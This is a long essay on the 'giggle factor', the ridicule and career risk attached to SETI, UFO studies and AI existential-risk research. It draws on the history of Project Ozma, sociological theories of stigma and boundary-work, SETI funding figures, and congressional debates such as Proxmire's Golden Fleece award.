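# The "Giggle Factor": Ridicule and Career Risk in the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence and in AI Risk Research

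## The giggle factor and the fields it attached to

The giggle factor is the tendency of a research subject to provoke laughter because of what people associate with it, whatever the quality of the work. Astronomers use the phrase mostly about the search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI), which looks for radio signals or other signs of technology beyond Earth. The study of unidentified flying objects (UFOs) and research on whether advanced artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe have a similar reputation. Some of the scientists involved believe they have lost money, jobs or standing because of the laughter. This is hard to establish, because people also laugh at ideas they have good reasons to doubt, and because scientists can lose grants for many reasons.

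The phrase was in use in Washington by 1992, when congressional staffers told Veggeberg, in *NASA Search For Extraterrestrials Faces Uncertain Funding Future*, that the giggle factor was SETI's main problem. They said a representative could get into print by taking an easy, unfair jab at the program. Stephen Garber's chapter in NASA's *Archaeology, Anthropology and Interstellar Communication* (2015) traces the jokes to the popular press, which had long linked the search with "little green men" and UFOs. In *Visions of Human Futures in Space and SETI* (2017), the astronomer Wright and the anthropologist Oman-Reagan applied the term more widely, to work on asteroid defense and on human settlements in space. They write that the public, politicians and fellow scientists all fail to take such work seriously. Ridicule from politicians can lead to budget cuts, while scientists on hiring committees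 who dismiss the work can deny researchers jobs.

Laughter is poor evidence about the quality of an idea. Science Musings' *The progress of science is worth a few giggles* imagines a journal returning the early papers of Einstein, then a patent clerk, with compliments on their high giggle factor. The example relies on hindsight, because most manuscripts that claim to overturn all of physics are wrong.

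### What a SETI search does

In April 1960 Frank Drake, a 29-year-old astronomer at the National Radio Astronomy Observatory in Green Bank, West Virginia, pointed an 85-foot radio dish at Tau Ceti and later the same day at Epsilon Eridani. Both stars are roughly Sun-like and about eleven light-years away. Drake had worked out that the dish could detect the strongest transmissions then made on Earth from about ten light-years away, so the nearest stars were just about within reach. He called the search Project Ozma, after the queen of the land of Oz.

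The receiver picked up a slice of the radio spectrum only 100 hertz wide, near 1,420 megahertz. Hydrogen, the most common element in the universe, emits at that frequency (a wavelength of 21 centimeters), and Shostak explains in *Project Ozma* that it was chosen because any technologically sophisticated society would know it. The slice moved by about 100 hertz a minute, so a single pass over 400 kilohertz took some 67 hours of listening. Natural radio sources spread their energy over a much wider range, so a strong signal in so narrow a slice would suggest a transmitter. A pen recorded the signal on a moving chart.

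Most of the skill in searching for extraterrestrial signals lies in ruling out sources on Earth. Minutes after Project Ozma's dish first turned to Epsilon Eridani, the recording pen began banging against its stop eight times a second. Drake recalls in *A Reminiscence of Project Ozma* that the team swung the dish off the star and the signal vanished, as a real one would. When they swung it back, they heard nothing, so the test was inconclusive. They put a small horn antenna out of the control-room window to pick up local interference. About ten days later the pulses returned, just as strong in the horn as in the dish, so the source had to be human, probably a passing aircraft. Two months of observing produced no other candidate.

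Drake planned the first SETI search with possible criticism in mind. He chose the 21-centimeter line partly because the same receiver could then look for the effect of magnetic fields on hydrogen, which was respectable astronomy, so nobody could call the equipment a waste. The unusual parts cost about $2,000. Drake recalled that no one ever complained. One director of the observatory approved the idea over lunch at a roadside diner, and the next urged the team to hurry.

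An employee told a friend in Ohio about the signal, which was a false alarm, and the friend told a reporter. The observatory declined to comment. Nearly two decades later, Drake wrote that many people still believed the team had heard another civilization and that some government agency had covered it up.

### Astrobiology and the study of UFO reports

Astrobiology is the study of how life begins and evolves, where in the universe it exists, and what may become of it. Much of its search for life elsewhere concerns biosignatures, which are observable signs of any kind of life. The standard example is atmospheric oxygen, which photosynthesis maintains on Earth. SETI looks for signs of technology, called technosignatures, and some researchers have deliberately adopted that word as a new name for the field. Wright (2018) explains in *Taxonomy and Jargon in SETI as an Interdisciplinary Field of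 Study* that "intelligence" in SETI means only using technology whose effects we can detect, so thinking beings without such technology would not count.

Astronomers have found ways for a lifeless planet to build up oxygen in its atmosphere, so a biosignature may always have a non-biological explanation. Wright thinks a narrow-band radio signal would be much harder to explain away and easier to detect. But searching for one means guessing at the psychology and sociology of aliens as well as their biology, and it is unclear how good those guesses can be.

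UFO research starts with reports of things people have already seen in Earth's sky. The US government now calls them unidentified anomalous phenomena (UAP), and neither name implies an alien origin. The modern story dates from June 24, 1947, when the amateur pilot Kenneth Arnold saw nine objects flying in formation near Mount Rainier. According to the astrophysicist Adam Frank in *Alien life is no joke*, Arnold described the objects as crescents that moved like a saucer skipped across water, but newspapers turned them into "flying saucers". Within six months, Frank writes, more than 140 papers had run the story, and sightings of saucers multiplied.

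Investigators of UFO reports usually work from testimony about a past event. Nobody can repeat Arnold's flight to check what he saw, as Drake could check a signal by pointing the dish again. Frank notes that government studies found reasonable explanations for all but a small percentage of sightings, and that many of the rest had too little data even to begin identifying the object. He concludes that no UFO evidence yet meets the standard astrobiologists would have to meet to claim life on another planet.

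The public probably treats all this as one subject partly because aliens figure in all of it. Centauri Dreams' *Putting the ‘Giggle Factor’ to Rest* (2014) describes a House committee hearing on SETI at which members asked the scientists about the television series *Ancient Aliens*, UFO visits and Project Blue Book, the Air Force's old UFO investigation. Wright and Oman-Reagan accept that UFO lore is much of the explanation but think, with good reason, that it is insufficient, since crystals, constellations and quantum physics also have New Age followings and the physicists who study them do not get the same snickers. They put more weight on science fiction, most of which they consider campy at best. When someone mentions alien life, listeners, including many scientists, immediately think of bad dialogue and cheap costumes. They also wonder whether the giggle is a nervous one, since a rival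 civilization might threaten people's idea of humanity's place in the universe in a way that slime on another planet would not. They support their case with argument and examples but do not test what audiences actually have in mind when they laugh.

### AI risk research

AI risk research asks whether advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, up to human extinction, and how to prevent one. In *Cambridge, Cabs and Copenhagen*, the philosopher Huw Price (2013) described the founding of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, an early academic home for this research that also studies dangers from other technologies. Price's central worry was that machines might come to control their surroundings better than people do. Even without malice, an automated furniture factory with the simple goal of making more furniture might take over resources that people need to survive. In May 2023,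 many prominent AI scientists signed a one-sentence statement calling for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

Two images are often attached to AI risk. One is the killer robot, usually the metal skeleton from the *Terminator* films. In BBC News' *Why Terminator* (2019), AI researchers complained about how the films portray AI, and the article noted that news outlets had used stills from them to illustrate quite minor technical advances. AIhub's *Visuals of AI in the military domain* (2024) shows that the same robot appears in articles about autonomous weapons, a different subject with its own researchers. The other image is the prophet announcing the end of the world. In *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* (2026), the blogger Alex Wennerberg describes going to a book talk by a left-wing technology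 critic and asking why activists worried about extinction had so little to do with protesters against data centers. The audience laughed. This is a single anecdote about an audience sympathetic to the speaker, and people may have laughed for several reasons, but the laughter fits the giggle factor because it came before anyone had made an argument.

AI risk researchers also face an accusation that Drake never had to answer, that the fear is good for business. Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, calls extinction by AI a story that the industry has imposed, and Lennard (2026) makes the charge in the title of *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*. Whether or not it is right, this accusation is a claim about motives and interests rather than a form of ridicule.

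### Ridicule, doubt, fear and punishment

People who discuss the giggle factor often run together four things that need separate evidence.

- Ridicule is mockery that offers no reason to expect the work to fail. Senator Richard Bryan called NASA's SETI program "Martian-hunting", although it was listening for radio signals from the stars and had nothing to do with Mars.
- Doubt on the merits is an argument that the work will fail or is not worth its cost. The biologist Ernst Mayr objected that of some 50 billion species to have evolved on Earth only one had developed technology, so a search was practically certain to find nothing.
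- Fear of punishment is an expectation of loss that changes what a scientist does. When NASA moved SETI into its planetary science division, some of the scientists there did not want its problems to "taint" them, according to Garber's chapter in the NASA volume.
- Punishment itself is the loss. After Congress canceled NASA's search in 1993, its managers spent six months winding down grants and contracts and dissolving the team.

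In real cases, argument and ridicule come mixed. Mayr had a serious argument, but he also called SETI a "waste of time" and spoke of "pipe dreams". As *Why They Disagree* (2025) reconstructs his case against AI risk, the investor Marc Andreessen argues that claims of extinction by AI have no testable hypotheses and are therefore religious speculation. The complaint about testability deserves an answer, but the comparison with religion adds little besides scorn.

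In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, Price (2023) tried to separate ridicule from doubt in a reply to the journal *Nature*, which had dismissed "fearmongering narratives" about existential risk. Price argued that the worse a possible disaster is, the less probable it has to be before we can safely ignore it, so anyone who wants to dismiss the risk needs an unusually strong case, which name-calling doesn't provide. The principle is sound, but applied carelessly it would oblige everyone to take seriously any story that was terrible enough. Price, a founder of the Cambridge center, was also not neutral. A person who accepts the principle but thinks the probability is too low to bother with is expressing doubt, which is not evidence of a giggle factor.

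### How a career can suffer

Researchers who study a ridiculed subject risk losing grants, jobs and tenure, publications, students, and the respect of colleagues. Undark's *The Pitfalls of Searching for Alien Life* describes how Don Donderi, a psychologist at McGill University in Montreal who also studied UFO reports, missed out on grant money and students. He applied for extra money from an existing federal grant to find out what people in northern Quebec thought they had seen in the sky. The application failed, and he never tried again. Nothing in the article shows that the reviewers rejected it because they found the subject ridiculous, and they may just have thought the proposal was weak. When he retired in 2009, he offered to teach a free seminar on the evidence for UFOs and alien abductions, which would have given him students in the subject, but his department refused. Donderi already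 had tenure when he began writing about the paranormal in the 1970s, and he continued to be promoted, including to associate dean.

Young researchers have the most to lose in hiring and tenure, and Undark reports that the threat of being written off as a kook weighs especially on them. The stigma does not always prevent publication. In 2018 Avi Loeb, then chair of Harvard's astronomy department, and the postdoctoral fellow Shmuel Bialy suggested in a leading journal that the interstellar object 'Oumuamua might be artificial. The journal accepted the paper within days. Any harm was to their standing among other scientists. One astrophysicist tweeted that the authors "insult honest scientific inquiry", and another called the paper sensationalist, though Loeb said at the time that almost all his colleagues had reacted favorably. A department chair can also withstand public criticism, so we can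 infer little from his case about what would happen to a graduate student.

### The kinds of evidence

Even people inside a field disagree about how it treats its members. Big Think reported that Jill Tarter, who had spent decades in SETI, challenged Loeb over his description of other scientists in the field, and that Loeb replied by talking about SETI's lack of funding. Testimony alone cannot settle such a dispute, and the other kinds of evidence also have gaps.

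| Kind of evidence | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | How laughter could lead to a lost job or an abandoned project | A plausible mechanism may hardly ever operate |
| Political records | Who mocked a program, and when it lost its money | Politicians may joke about a program they would have cut anyway |
| Documents and fieldwork | How scientists draw the borders of their field | Much depends on which documents and people the researcher chose |
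| Counts of grants, degrees, jobs or papers | How small a field is, and whether it grows | A small number has many possible causes |
| Personal accounts | What one person went through | Memory is partial, and those who left the field seldom tell their story |
| Surveys | How many people report ridicule or fear it | Those with strong feelings may be likelier to answer, and a fear is not an event |
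| Experiments | Whether an association by itself lowers people's judgment of the work | Participants judge invented cases, with nobody's job at stake |

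## How laughter at a subject could damage a researcher's career

Sociologists, psychologists and SETI researchers have described four ways that laughter at a subject could damage a researcher's career. Researchers may lose credibility because they seem close to a disreputable group. Other scientists may dismiss the subject as unscientific to protect their own position. Researchers may keep quiet because they overestimate how much their colleagues disapprove. And a field that has lost its funding may have too few people left to ask for more.

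### Stigma by association

The sociologist Erving Goffman studied people whom others look down on because of a disability, an illness, a criminal record or their race. *Stigma and Social Identity*, a chapter of his 1963 book, also considers the people close to them. The wife of a mental patient or the daughter of a former convict has done nothing discreditable, yet others treat her partly as if she had. Goffman called this a courtesy stigma. He reprinted a letter to an advice column from a 12-year-old girl whose classmates' mothers told them to keep away from her because her father had been in prison. He thought the discredit weakened with each step, so a friend of the girl would share a little of it and that friend's friend less. Because the discredit spreads this way, people tend to avoid or end such ties.

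Goffman's evidence is mostly memoirs, interviews and letters about personal relationships. Applying his idea to research subjects takes an extra step, because an astronomer who searches for radio signals usually has no tie to people who report alien abductions, and the audience has to imagine one. A member of a hiring committee might hear the word "aliens", think of flying saucers and mark the candidate down. An astronomer with nothing against SETI might decide not to put her name on a paper about it.

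A supervisor may do the same damage out of kindness. The psychologist Cory Clark, interviewed in Undark's *The Threat of Self-Censorship in Science* (2023), said that scientists sometimes advise a colleague or student to stay away from a controversial topic to protect that person's reputation. A student who takes this advice can give up the subject without ever meeting anyone hostile to it.

Goffman noticed that people who represent a stigmatized group often campaign for a softer name. The staff of the New York League for the Hard of Hearing, for example, agreed to drop the word "deaf" from their letters, speeches and conversation. SETI researchers similarly adopted "technosignatures", a word Jill Tarter coined in 2007. *Searches for Technosignatures* (Wright, 2019) reports that the NASA official Michael New told a 2018 workshop that the new word "doesn't provoke as many antibodies" at the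 agency. New explained that people at NASA associated "SETI" with the canceled radio program, so the new name may have distanced the field from a political defeat more than from flying saucers.

### Boundary-work

Philosophers have long looked for a feature that all science has and nothing else does, but they have not agreed on one. Gieryn (1983), in *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, asked instead how scientists draw the line in practice and what they gain by it. He used "boundary-work" to mean publicly crediting science with qualities chosen to exclude a rival activity. He thought scientists did this to expand into others' territory, to keep rivals out, or to protect themselves from outside control, and he gave a historical case of each.

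The physicist John Tyndall campaigned for science in Victorian England, when jobs and money for scientists were scarce. The churches had great influence over education, and engineers got the credit for industrial progress. Tyndall described science as useful and based on observed facts when he contrasted it with religion, but as theoretical, and worth having as culture even if it had no use, when he contrasted it with engineering. Gieryn did not think Tyndall was being dishonest in choosing a description to suit each opponent, since both descriptions are true of science.

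Gieryn's example of keeping rivals out is phrenology, whose followers claimed to read a person's character from the bumps on the skull. An 1803 article in the *Edinburgh Review* called it "trash" and "despicable trumpery". Edinburgh's anatomists and their allies also argued that its claims were too vague to test, that it had religious and political aims, and that only experts could judge it. George Combe, its leading advocate in the city, replied that most of the experts had already declared their contempt, and he invited the public to look for themselves. Edinburgh University denied him its chair of logic, the Edinburgh School of Arts closed its lecture halls to phrenologists, and the British Association for the Advancement of Science would not let him form a section. Scientists meanwhile adopted some phrenological ideas in physiological psychology while still excluding Combe.

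The third case is a 1982 report by the National Academy of Sciences, written when the Reagan administration feared that open American science was helping the Soviet military. The report's panel separated basic university research from technology, and argued that the government should leave basic research alone because so little of the leakage came from it. Elsewhere the panel argued that basic research deserved more money because technology depended on it.

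Phrenology is the closest of these cases to a ridiculed subject today, but it was wrong. The philosopher William Hamilton carried out experiments that apparently contradicted Combe's claim that the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, controlled sexual activity and was larger in men. Ridicule, self-interest and exclusion can therefore all be present even when a subject deserves to fail. Gieryn's theory needs to be used with care because it can explain who gains from a boundary, but not whether the boundary is in the right place.

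Gieryn expected specialists to use the same tactic, boundary-work, against neighboring fields within science. An astrobiologist asking Congress for money would then have a reason to say that her field has nothing to do with SETI, even if she privately thought SETI was reasonable. A courtesy stigma falls on people whatever they do, whereas scientists who do boundary-work out of fear of the stigma shift the harm to others.

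### Misjudged disapproval

Pluralistic ignorance occurs when members of a group systematically misjudge what the others believe. *Pro-Climate Sentiments Are More Common Than You Think*, an Association for Psychological Science article on the subject, describes a conference speaker who asked the audience what percentage of people were skeptical of climate change. Some said 30 and others 50, but the speaker then put the figure at around 5.

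A researcher can lose a job because colleagues fear each other's disapproval, even when hardly any of them disapprove of the subject. Suppose most astronomers in a department think SETI is reasonable to work on, but each has heard jokes about it and has never heard anyone defend it. Each concludes that the others disapprove and either laughs along or says nothing, and others take the silence as further evidence of disapproval. Students choose other subjects, and a committee passes over a job candidate whom most of its members privately favored.

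Clark and her colleagues found signs of this in a survey of psychology professors about politically charged research. PsyPost's *Psychology professors often self-censor on controversial topics, study finds* reports that many professors kept quiet for fear of ostracism, name-calling and attacks on social media, and that tenured professors were about as afraid as untenured ones. Yet most opposed suppressing research on moral grounds and expressed contempt for peers who organized petitions to retract papers. In Times Higher Education's *Psychologists self-censoring ‘taboo’ beliefs, survey finds*, Clark said the results pointed to a vocal minority whom their colleagues broadly disliked. The Association for Psychological Science's *Public May Overestimate Pushback Against Controversial Research Findings* reports a similar mistake among members of the public, who overestimated how many people would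 support harmful reactions to controversial findings. PsyPost's *People consistently overestimate the social backlash of changing their political beliefs* reports that people also overestimate the backlash they would face from political allies.

All of this research concerns political or offensive claims, and people may behave differently when a subject is merely funny. The fear may also be accurate even if few people are scornful. One scornful committee member can block a candidate whom the others only mildly support, and a vocal minority can do a lot of harm on social media.

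*From Extraterrestrial Microbes to Alien Intelligence* (Eldadi, Tenenbaum and Loeb, 2025) cites a survey in which 58.2 percent of astrobiologists thought that intelligent aliens probably exist. The result hints at quiet sympathy for SETI, and Eldadi and his coauthors take it as support for the search. But a scientist can believe in distant civilizations and still think that looking for them is hopeless.

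### The funding loop

In *SETI is Part of Astrobiology*, the astronomer Jason Wright (2018) describes how a lack of funding could hold the field back even after the ridicule stopped. NASA's calls for research proposals either ignored SETI or excluded it. Without grants, professors could not train students. With few trained people, the field developed few detailed search plans and had few scientists to argue for them when the National Academies asked astronomers what the country should fund. A committee might then see so few SETI submissions and conclude that the field had little merit. Other parts of astrobiology had NASA money throughout this time, so they had both plans and advocates.

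A year later, Wright gave figures for this loop. Federal spending on SETI had averaged about $260,000 a year over 18 years, enough to employ one or two people full time. He called most people in the field "hobbyists" who wrote papers in their spare time about searches they would carry out if someone paid for them. Only two universities in the world regularly taught a graduate course in SETI. *NASA and the Search for Technosignatures* (2018), the report of a NASA workshop, adds that the lack of money made it harder for researchers to travel to conferences, publish and advise students. The most recent count, in *Results of ten years of UCLA SETI searches* (2026), is 11 NASA grants between 1994 and 2024, worth about $4.2 million in total. Adjusted for inflation, that was 0.0007 percent of the agency's budget.

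Private donors gave far more than the government, including three gifts of over $10 million each. Wright argues that this did not break the loop because much of the resulting work took place outside universities and so trained few students. *The radio search for technosignatures in the decade 2020-2030* (2019) likewise blames the lack of federal money for largely destroying the field's research ecosystem, including conferences, fellowships, teaching and seats on national committees. Eldadi and colleagues describe a loop based on reputation, in which SETI lacks credibility because it lacks funding, and vice versa.

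These accounts all come from people asking for money, but the mechanism is plausible because a field without grants will struggle to train students. However, the loop cannot explain how the field became small. It would work the same way if Congress had cut SETI for good reasons. So the field's small size is not evidence that anyone is laughing at it today.

### Is SETI more speculative than the search for dark matter?

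Wright and Oman-Reagan tried to show that people do not laugh only at weak research by comparing SETI with the search for dark matter particles, which hardly anyone finds funny. Galaxies and the gas within them move in ways that ordinary gravity acting on ordinary matter cannot explain. Many physicists suspect that an undiscovered dark matter particle pervades the universe. Some run sensitive detectors, often deep underground, and wait for such a particle to strike an atomic nucleus and make it recoil.

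Wright and Oman-Reagan argue that the search for dark matter particles and SETI have the same structure. In each, researchers guess how the target would affect matter or light, then look for that effect. Either search might never succeed, because the dark matter particle might not exist or might never interact with ordinary matter, and aliens might be absent or undetectable. In that case, both searches would produce only upper limits on how strong or common their targets could be. Governments readily fund the dark matter search but barely fund SETI, and they conclude that the giggle factor must be part of the reason. Wright later argued that SETI has an advantage, because we know from our own existence that technological species arise naturally.

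However, we have independent evidence of dark matter and none of aliens, as Wright and Oman-Reagan concede. Misiaszek and Rossi (2023), in *Direct detection of dark matter*, call the indirect evidence from astrophysics overwhelming, although direct searches have found only a few disputed signals. Eldadi and his coauthors therefore go too far when they call dark matter "entirely theoretical". Physicists need to explain why galaxies move as they do, whereas no known observation requires aliens to explain it. Our own existence is also weaker evidence for aliens than Wright suggests, because we would find ourselves here whether technological species were common or had arisen only once.

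The motions of galaxies show that physicists are missing something, but they do not show that it is a particle any detector could catch. Direct searches for such a particle are therefore a gamble too.

The searches also differ in what scientists learn when they find nothing. Physicists can estimate from gravity how much dark matter should be passing through a laboratory, so an empty detector rules out particles that interact more strongly than a certain limit. Nobody has a comparable estimate for alien transmitters. *Quantifying the Fermi paradox via passive SETI* (2025) instead considers how likely we would be to have noticed at least one signal by now if there were N of them in the galaxy. In the simplest case, each signal has the same small chance p of having been noticed, and the chance of noticing none is (1 − p)^N. If p is one in a million and there are 1,000 signals, the chance of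 noticing none is 99.9 percent, so silence is almost no evidence against there being that many. With 5 million signals, the chance is under 1 percent, so silence is strong evidence against there being that many.

A radio search probably has only a tiny chance of finding a signal. *How Much SETI Has Been Done?* (Wright, Kanodia and Lubar, 2018) uses an eight-dimensional model of the places and ways in which a radio signal might turn up, and calculates that several large searches had together covered about the same fraction of it as a hot tub or small swimming pool is of the Earth's oceans. Wright takes this as a reason to keep looking, because the failures so far do not show that there is nothing to find. A skeptic can use the same figure to argue that another decade of silence would teach us very little.

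Some kinds of SETI can learn more than others from finding nothing. A civilization using enormous amounts of energy should give off waste heat that infrared telescopes could detect. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (2014) argues that a thorough search for this heat could show that such civilizations are absent, while a radio search can only fail to find one kind of signal. *Type III Societies (Apparently) Do Not Exist* (2016), whose title refers to civilizations that control the energy of a whole galaxy, calls SETI's null results a "spectacular success", because as far as anyone knew in 1960 the universe might have been full of aliens. In *Strategies and Advice for the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (2021), Wright urged his colleagues to imitate dark matter physicists, who lower their upper limits with each new instrument, and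 warned that SETI would otherwise look like a lottery ticket.

I think the comparison with dark matter shows less than it was meant to. It shows that a funding agency cannot reject SETI merely because aliens may not exist. But a reviewer could prefer dark matter research because it has independent evidence and its failures are more informative, without finding SETI funny. The search for alien microbes is a harder comparison for the skeptic to answer, because there is no independent evidence for them either. According to Eldadi and colleagues, the Habitable Worlds Observatory, a planned space telescope that will look for signs of microbes, is to receive more than $10 billion over two decades. The skeptic can answer that microbes are probably more common than technology. In the survey of astrobiologists, 86.6 percent thought that basic life probably exists elsewhere, against 58.2 percent for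 intelligent life. That gap is much smaller than the gap in funding, though opinions about the whole universe are a poor guide to what a telescope could find nearby.

### Ridicule as a filter

Laughing at startling claims might be useful even if people sometimes laugh at good work. Scientists have too little time to examine every such claim, and most are wrong. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi (1963), in *The Potential Theory of Adsorption*, considered the authority of current scientific opinion indispensable to scientific institutions, although he called its dangers "an unceasing menace to scientific progress". He was not defending mockery, but mockery is an easy way to exercise that authority, and it may pick up real mistakes. Kramer (2020), in *I Laugh Because it's Absurd*, treats humor as a form of error detection, and van Laar (2008), in *Confrontation and Ridicule*, accepts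 that ridicule can be legitimate in argument but warns that it can harm a discussion.

The giggle factor falls on good and bad work alike, which weakens the strongest defense of ridicule, that it saves reviewers time. That defense depends on people laughing mostly at bad work. Suppose 10 of 1,000 proposals are sound, and each proposal takes a day to judge properly. If laughter stopped 90 percent of the unsound proposals and only 10 percent of the sound ones, reviewers would save 892 days and still read 9 of the 10 sound proposals among the remaining 108. If it stopped 90 percent of both, they would read 100 proposals, of which only one would be sound. Nine sound proposals would be lost, with no increase in the proportion of sound work among those left to read.

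Laughing at a whole subject can save time when the subject is a good guide to the quality of the research, as phrenology is today. It works badly when the research only superficially resembles something less credible, as a radio search resembles a flying saucer story, or when the people laughing do not look at the research. In the abstract of a 2004 lecture, published by the Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings, the speaker complains that critics blindly apply the chemist Irving Langmuir's criteria for "pathological science" to work they do not know in detail.

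The worst problem with using ridicule to filter out bad research is that mistakes are hard to discover. If ridicule keeps a subject from being funded, nobody collects the data that might show the subject deserved study. Ridicule may also drive away the scientists with the most reputation to lose, leaving the field with a larger share of people who do not care what their colleagues think. Those people will include cranks as well as brave researchers, so the field may come to deserve more ridicule than it did at first.

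### What each mechanism predicts

If discredit spreads by association, reviewers will probably score a proposal lower when it mentions aliens than when it describes the same measurements in neutral words. A reviewer who only doubts that the measurements are worth making will probably score both versions the same. Discredit by association would probably also hurt someone who has spent a career on SETI more than someone who once co-wrote a paper on it. Goffman suggested judging a stigma by how eminent a member of the stigmatized group can become without having to represent the group. By that measure, the stigma of SETI is weak if a famous astronomer can run a search and still be known mainly for her work on galaxies.

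If boundary-work explains why scientists distance themselves from SETI, documents should show that they do so most when their own money or authority is at stake, and that they give different reasons to different audiences. Self-interest is a poor explanation if they apply one standard consistently, including to their own speculative projects.

To find out whether researchers overestimate their colleagues' disapproval of a subject, a survey has to ask them both what they think of it and what they believe their colleagues think. If they do overestimate it, the second answer should be clearly more hostile than the first, and telling them the true figures should make them more willing to speak up or to take on a student. If the two answers match, the fear is realistic and better information will not help.

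If the funding loop explanation is right, a field will stay small long after the jokes have stopped. Several years of steady money for fellowships and university posts would then bring more dissertations, and later more and better proposals. If the money came but good proposals did not follow, a shortage of trained people was probably not what held the field back.

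## What the record of Congress shows about the loss of SETI's public money

Congress took money away from NASA's SETI program in 1978, 1981 and 1993. Each time, politicians joked about aliens, but they also gave reasons that could apply to any program, above all the cost. Records of their speeches, votes and budgets survive, so we can compare how they treated SETI with how they treated programs they didn't joke about.

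### The Golden Fleece

In February 1978 William Proxmire, a Democratic senator from Wisconsin, gave NASA his Golden Fleece, a monthly mock award for wasteful government spending, because it had asked for $2 million to begin a radio search. Proxmire also chaired the Senate subcommittee that handled NASA's money. In an article for the media company CAFE, David Kurlander quotes him accusing NASA of trying to take advantage of the public's enthusiasm for *Star Wars* and *Close Encounters of the Third Kind*. Proxmire also pointed to a federal deficit of $61 billion, and said the search should wait until the government had balanced its budget and cut income and social security taxes to zero. He and Edward Boland, a Democratic representative from Massachusetts, then removed the money.

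Accounts of the sum differ. Kurlander gives $2 million a year for seven years, or $14 million, while Proxmire later cited $2 million for the first year and $15 million over seven years. A magazine investigation put the first year at about $3 million. The $2 million figure is probably right, since Proxmire used it even though he had reason to quote a higher one.

Don Fuqua, a Florida representative who chaired the House subcommittee on space science, responded with two days of hearings that September, Congress's first on SETI. His subcommittee was friendly to SETI but feared its association with UFO believers, and worried that advance publicity would attract "fringe types". One witness, the physicist Philip Morrison, guessed that 85 of every 100 Americans thought a search was already under way. He suggested presenting SETI as one fairly cheap part of research on the origin of life. Another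 witness, the Harvard astrophysicist A.G.W. Cameron, questioned the search on its merits. He was not sure that humans would ever bother to build a beacon for others to find, so he could not assume that aliens had.

### Did NASA mislead Congress?

NASA did roughly what Morrison had suggested. It paid for SETI out of its budget for exobiology, the study of life beyond Earth, without listing SETI as a separate item. Robert Sheaffer, who had written a book on UFOs, obtained NASA's internal plan of August 1980 under the Freedom of Information Act and described it in *NASA Flimflams Congress*, an article in Reason. The plan called for $50.9 million over ten years, starting at $500,000 and peaking at $9.2 million in 1986. Donald DeVincenzi, who ran exobiology at NASA, told an editor at the magazine that there was "no SETI project", only a little work on how one might be done, but an organization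 chart in the plan listed him as SETI program scientist.

Sheaffer objected that Congress had refused a SETI program and NASA had gone ahead with a nearly identical one. He did not ridicule SETI itself. He thought that most scientists were at least moderately in favor of it and that NASA's technical approach was defensible. NASA could have replied that it was only developing equipment and that Congress had refused a search, but this defense is weak because there was a ten-year plan to use the equipment on telescopes. Ridicule may have contributed indirectly, because officials whose last open request had won a Golden Fleece had a reason to avoid the word SETI. If so, their caution let opponents argue that NASA had disregarded Congress's decision, which was a stronger objection than the original ridicule.

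Proxmire used that argument on July 30, 1981, when he complained to the Senate that NASA had "quietly continued" the work. He said NASA had spent $500,000 in 1980, had $1 million for 1981 and planned to spend another $1 million in 1982. The plan Sheaffer obtained had put the 1982 figure at $3.5 million, so NASA had probably scaled it back. Proxmire proposed to forbid NASA to spend any of the coming year's money on techniques for finding intelligent signals. His speech, which Cosmic Search's *Letters* (1982) reprints, gave four reasons:

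- A full program would cost at least $50.9 million over ten years, at a time when Congress was trying hard to cut spending.
- Intelligent aliens probably did not exist. Proxmire relied on the physicist Frank Tipler, who argued that any civilization able to send messages between the stars would also have developed interstellar travel and would already be in our solar system.
- A message might have left its source over a million years ago, so the senders could be extinct before anyone on Earth replied.
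- Paying for the search would send the wrong signal to taxpayers.

The first two reasons deserved an answer. Tipler assumed that a technological civilization would build intelligent, self-copying probes that would spread through the galaxy in a few million years. An editor at *Cosmic Search*, a magazine sympathetic to SETI, called that "one whopper of an assumption" and joked that a civilization with its own Senator Proxmire would never have launched the probes. Proxmire's third reason rested partly on a mistake. He told the Senate that scientists expected intelligent life only beyond our galaxy, but half of NASA's plan was to examine stars within about 75 light-years, whose signals would be at most about 75 years old.

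Proxmire also joked that anyone looking for intelligence should start in Washington, where it was hard enough to find. Jake Garn, the Republican managing the bill, repeated the joke and accepted the amendment. Walter Huddleston accepted it for the Democrats and praised Proxmire's diligence. Nobody spoke for SETI in the reprinted exchange. Its supporters made their case elsewhere. According to a reply published by NAAPO, an observatory group in Ohio, even a short break would scatter a team that had taken years to assemble.

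### Sagan's success and Conte's joke

The astronomer Carl Sagan, by then famous for his television series *Cosmos*, went to see Proxmire. In the usual account, Sagan argued that if technological civilizations usually destroyed themselves soon after inventing nuclear weapons, very few would be transmitting at any one time, and a search would probably find nothing. A signal would therefore be evidence that some civilizations survive. Proxmire cared about preventing nuclear war, and he stopped opposing the program. Sagan also organized a petition for SETI, signed by several Nobel laureates, which the journal *Science* published in 1982. NASA's SETI money resumed the following year at roughly $1.5 million a year.

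Proxmire's change of mind suggests that he had real doubts about SETI, because someone who only wanted a laugh would have had little reason to listen. But he may also have changed his mind because opposing a well-known scientist with a list of Nobel laureates could be embarrassing. CAFE gives Sagan only part of the credit for the change.

By 1990 NASA needed more money to build its equipment, and the jokes returned, though the program survived. Silvio Conte, a Republican from Massachusetts, told the House that of course there were flying saucers and advanced civilizations in space, but that nobody had to spend $6 million that year to find them, because anyone could buy the evidence for 75 cents in a supermarket tabloid. The joke equated a radio search with a tabloid story and did not address whether the search would succeed. In the same debate Ronald Machtley, a Republican from Rhode Island,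 made a budget argument instead, saying that the country could not spend money on curiosity while it had a deficit.

### A new name for the search

NASA renamed the program the High Resolution Microwave Survey and placed it within a larger effort called Toward Other Planetary Systems. The new name accurately described the method without mentioning extraterrestrials. Two of the survey's managers worked in NASA's Solar System Exploration Division, according to Coulter, Klein and colleagues in *Searching for Intelligent Life in the Universe*. One team was to point telescopes at chosen stars, and the other was to scan the whole sky with much less sensitivity. According to the 1980 plan, a new receiver would examine about 8 million channels at once, each as narrow as one hertz, whereas ordinary radio astronomy equipment handled about a thousand much wider ones.

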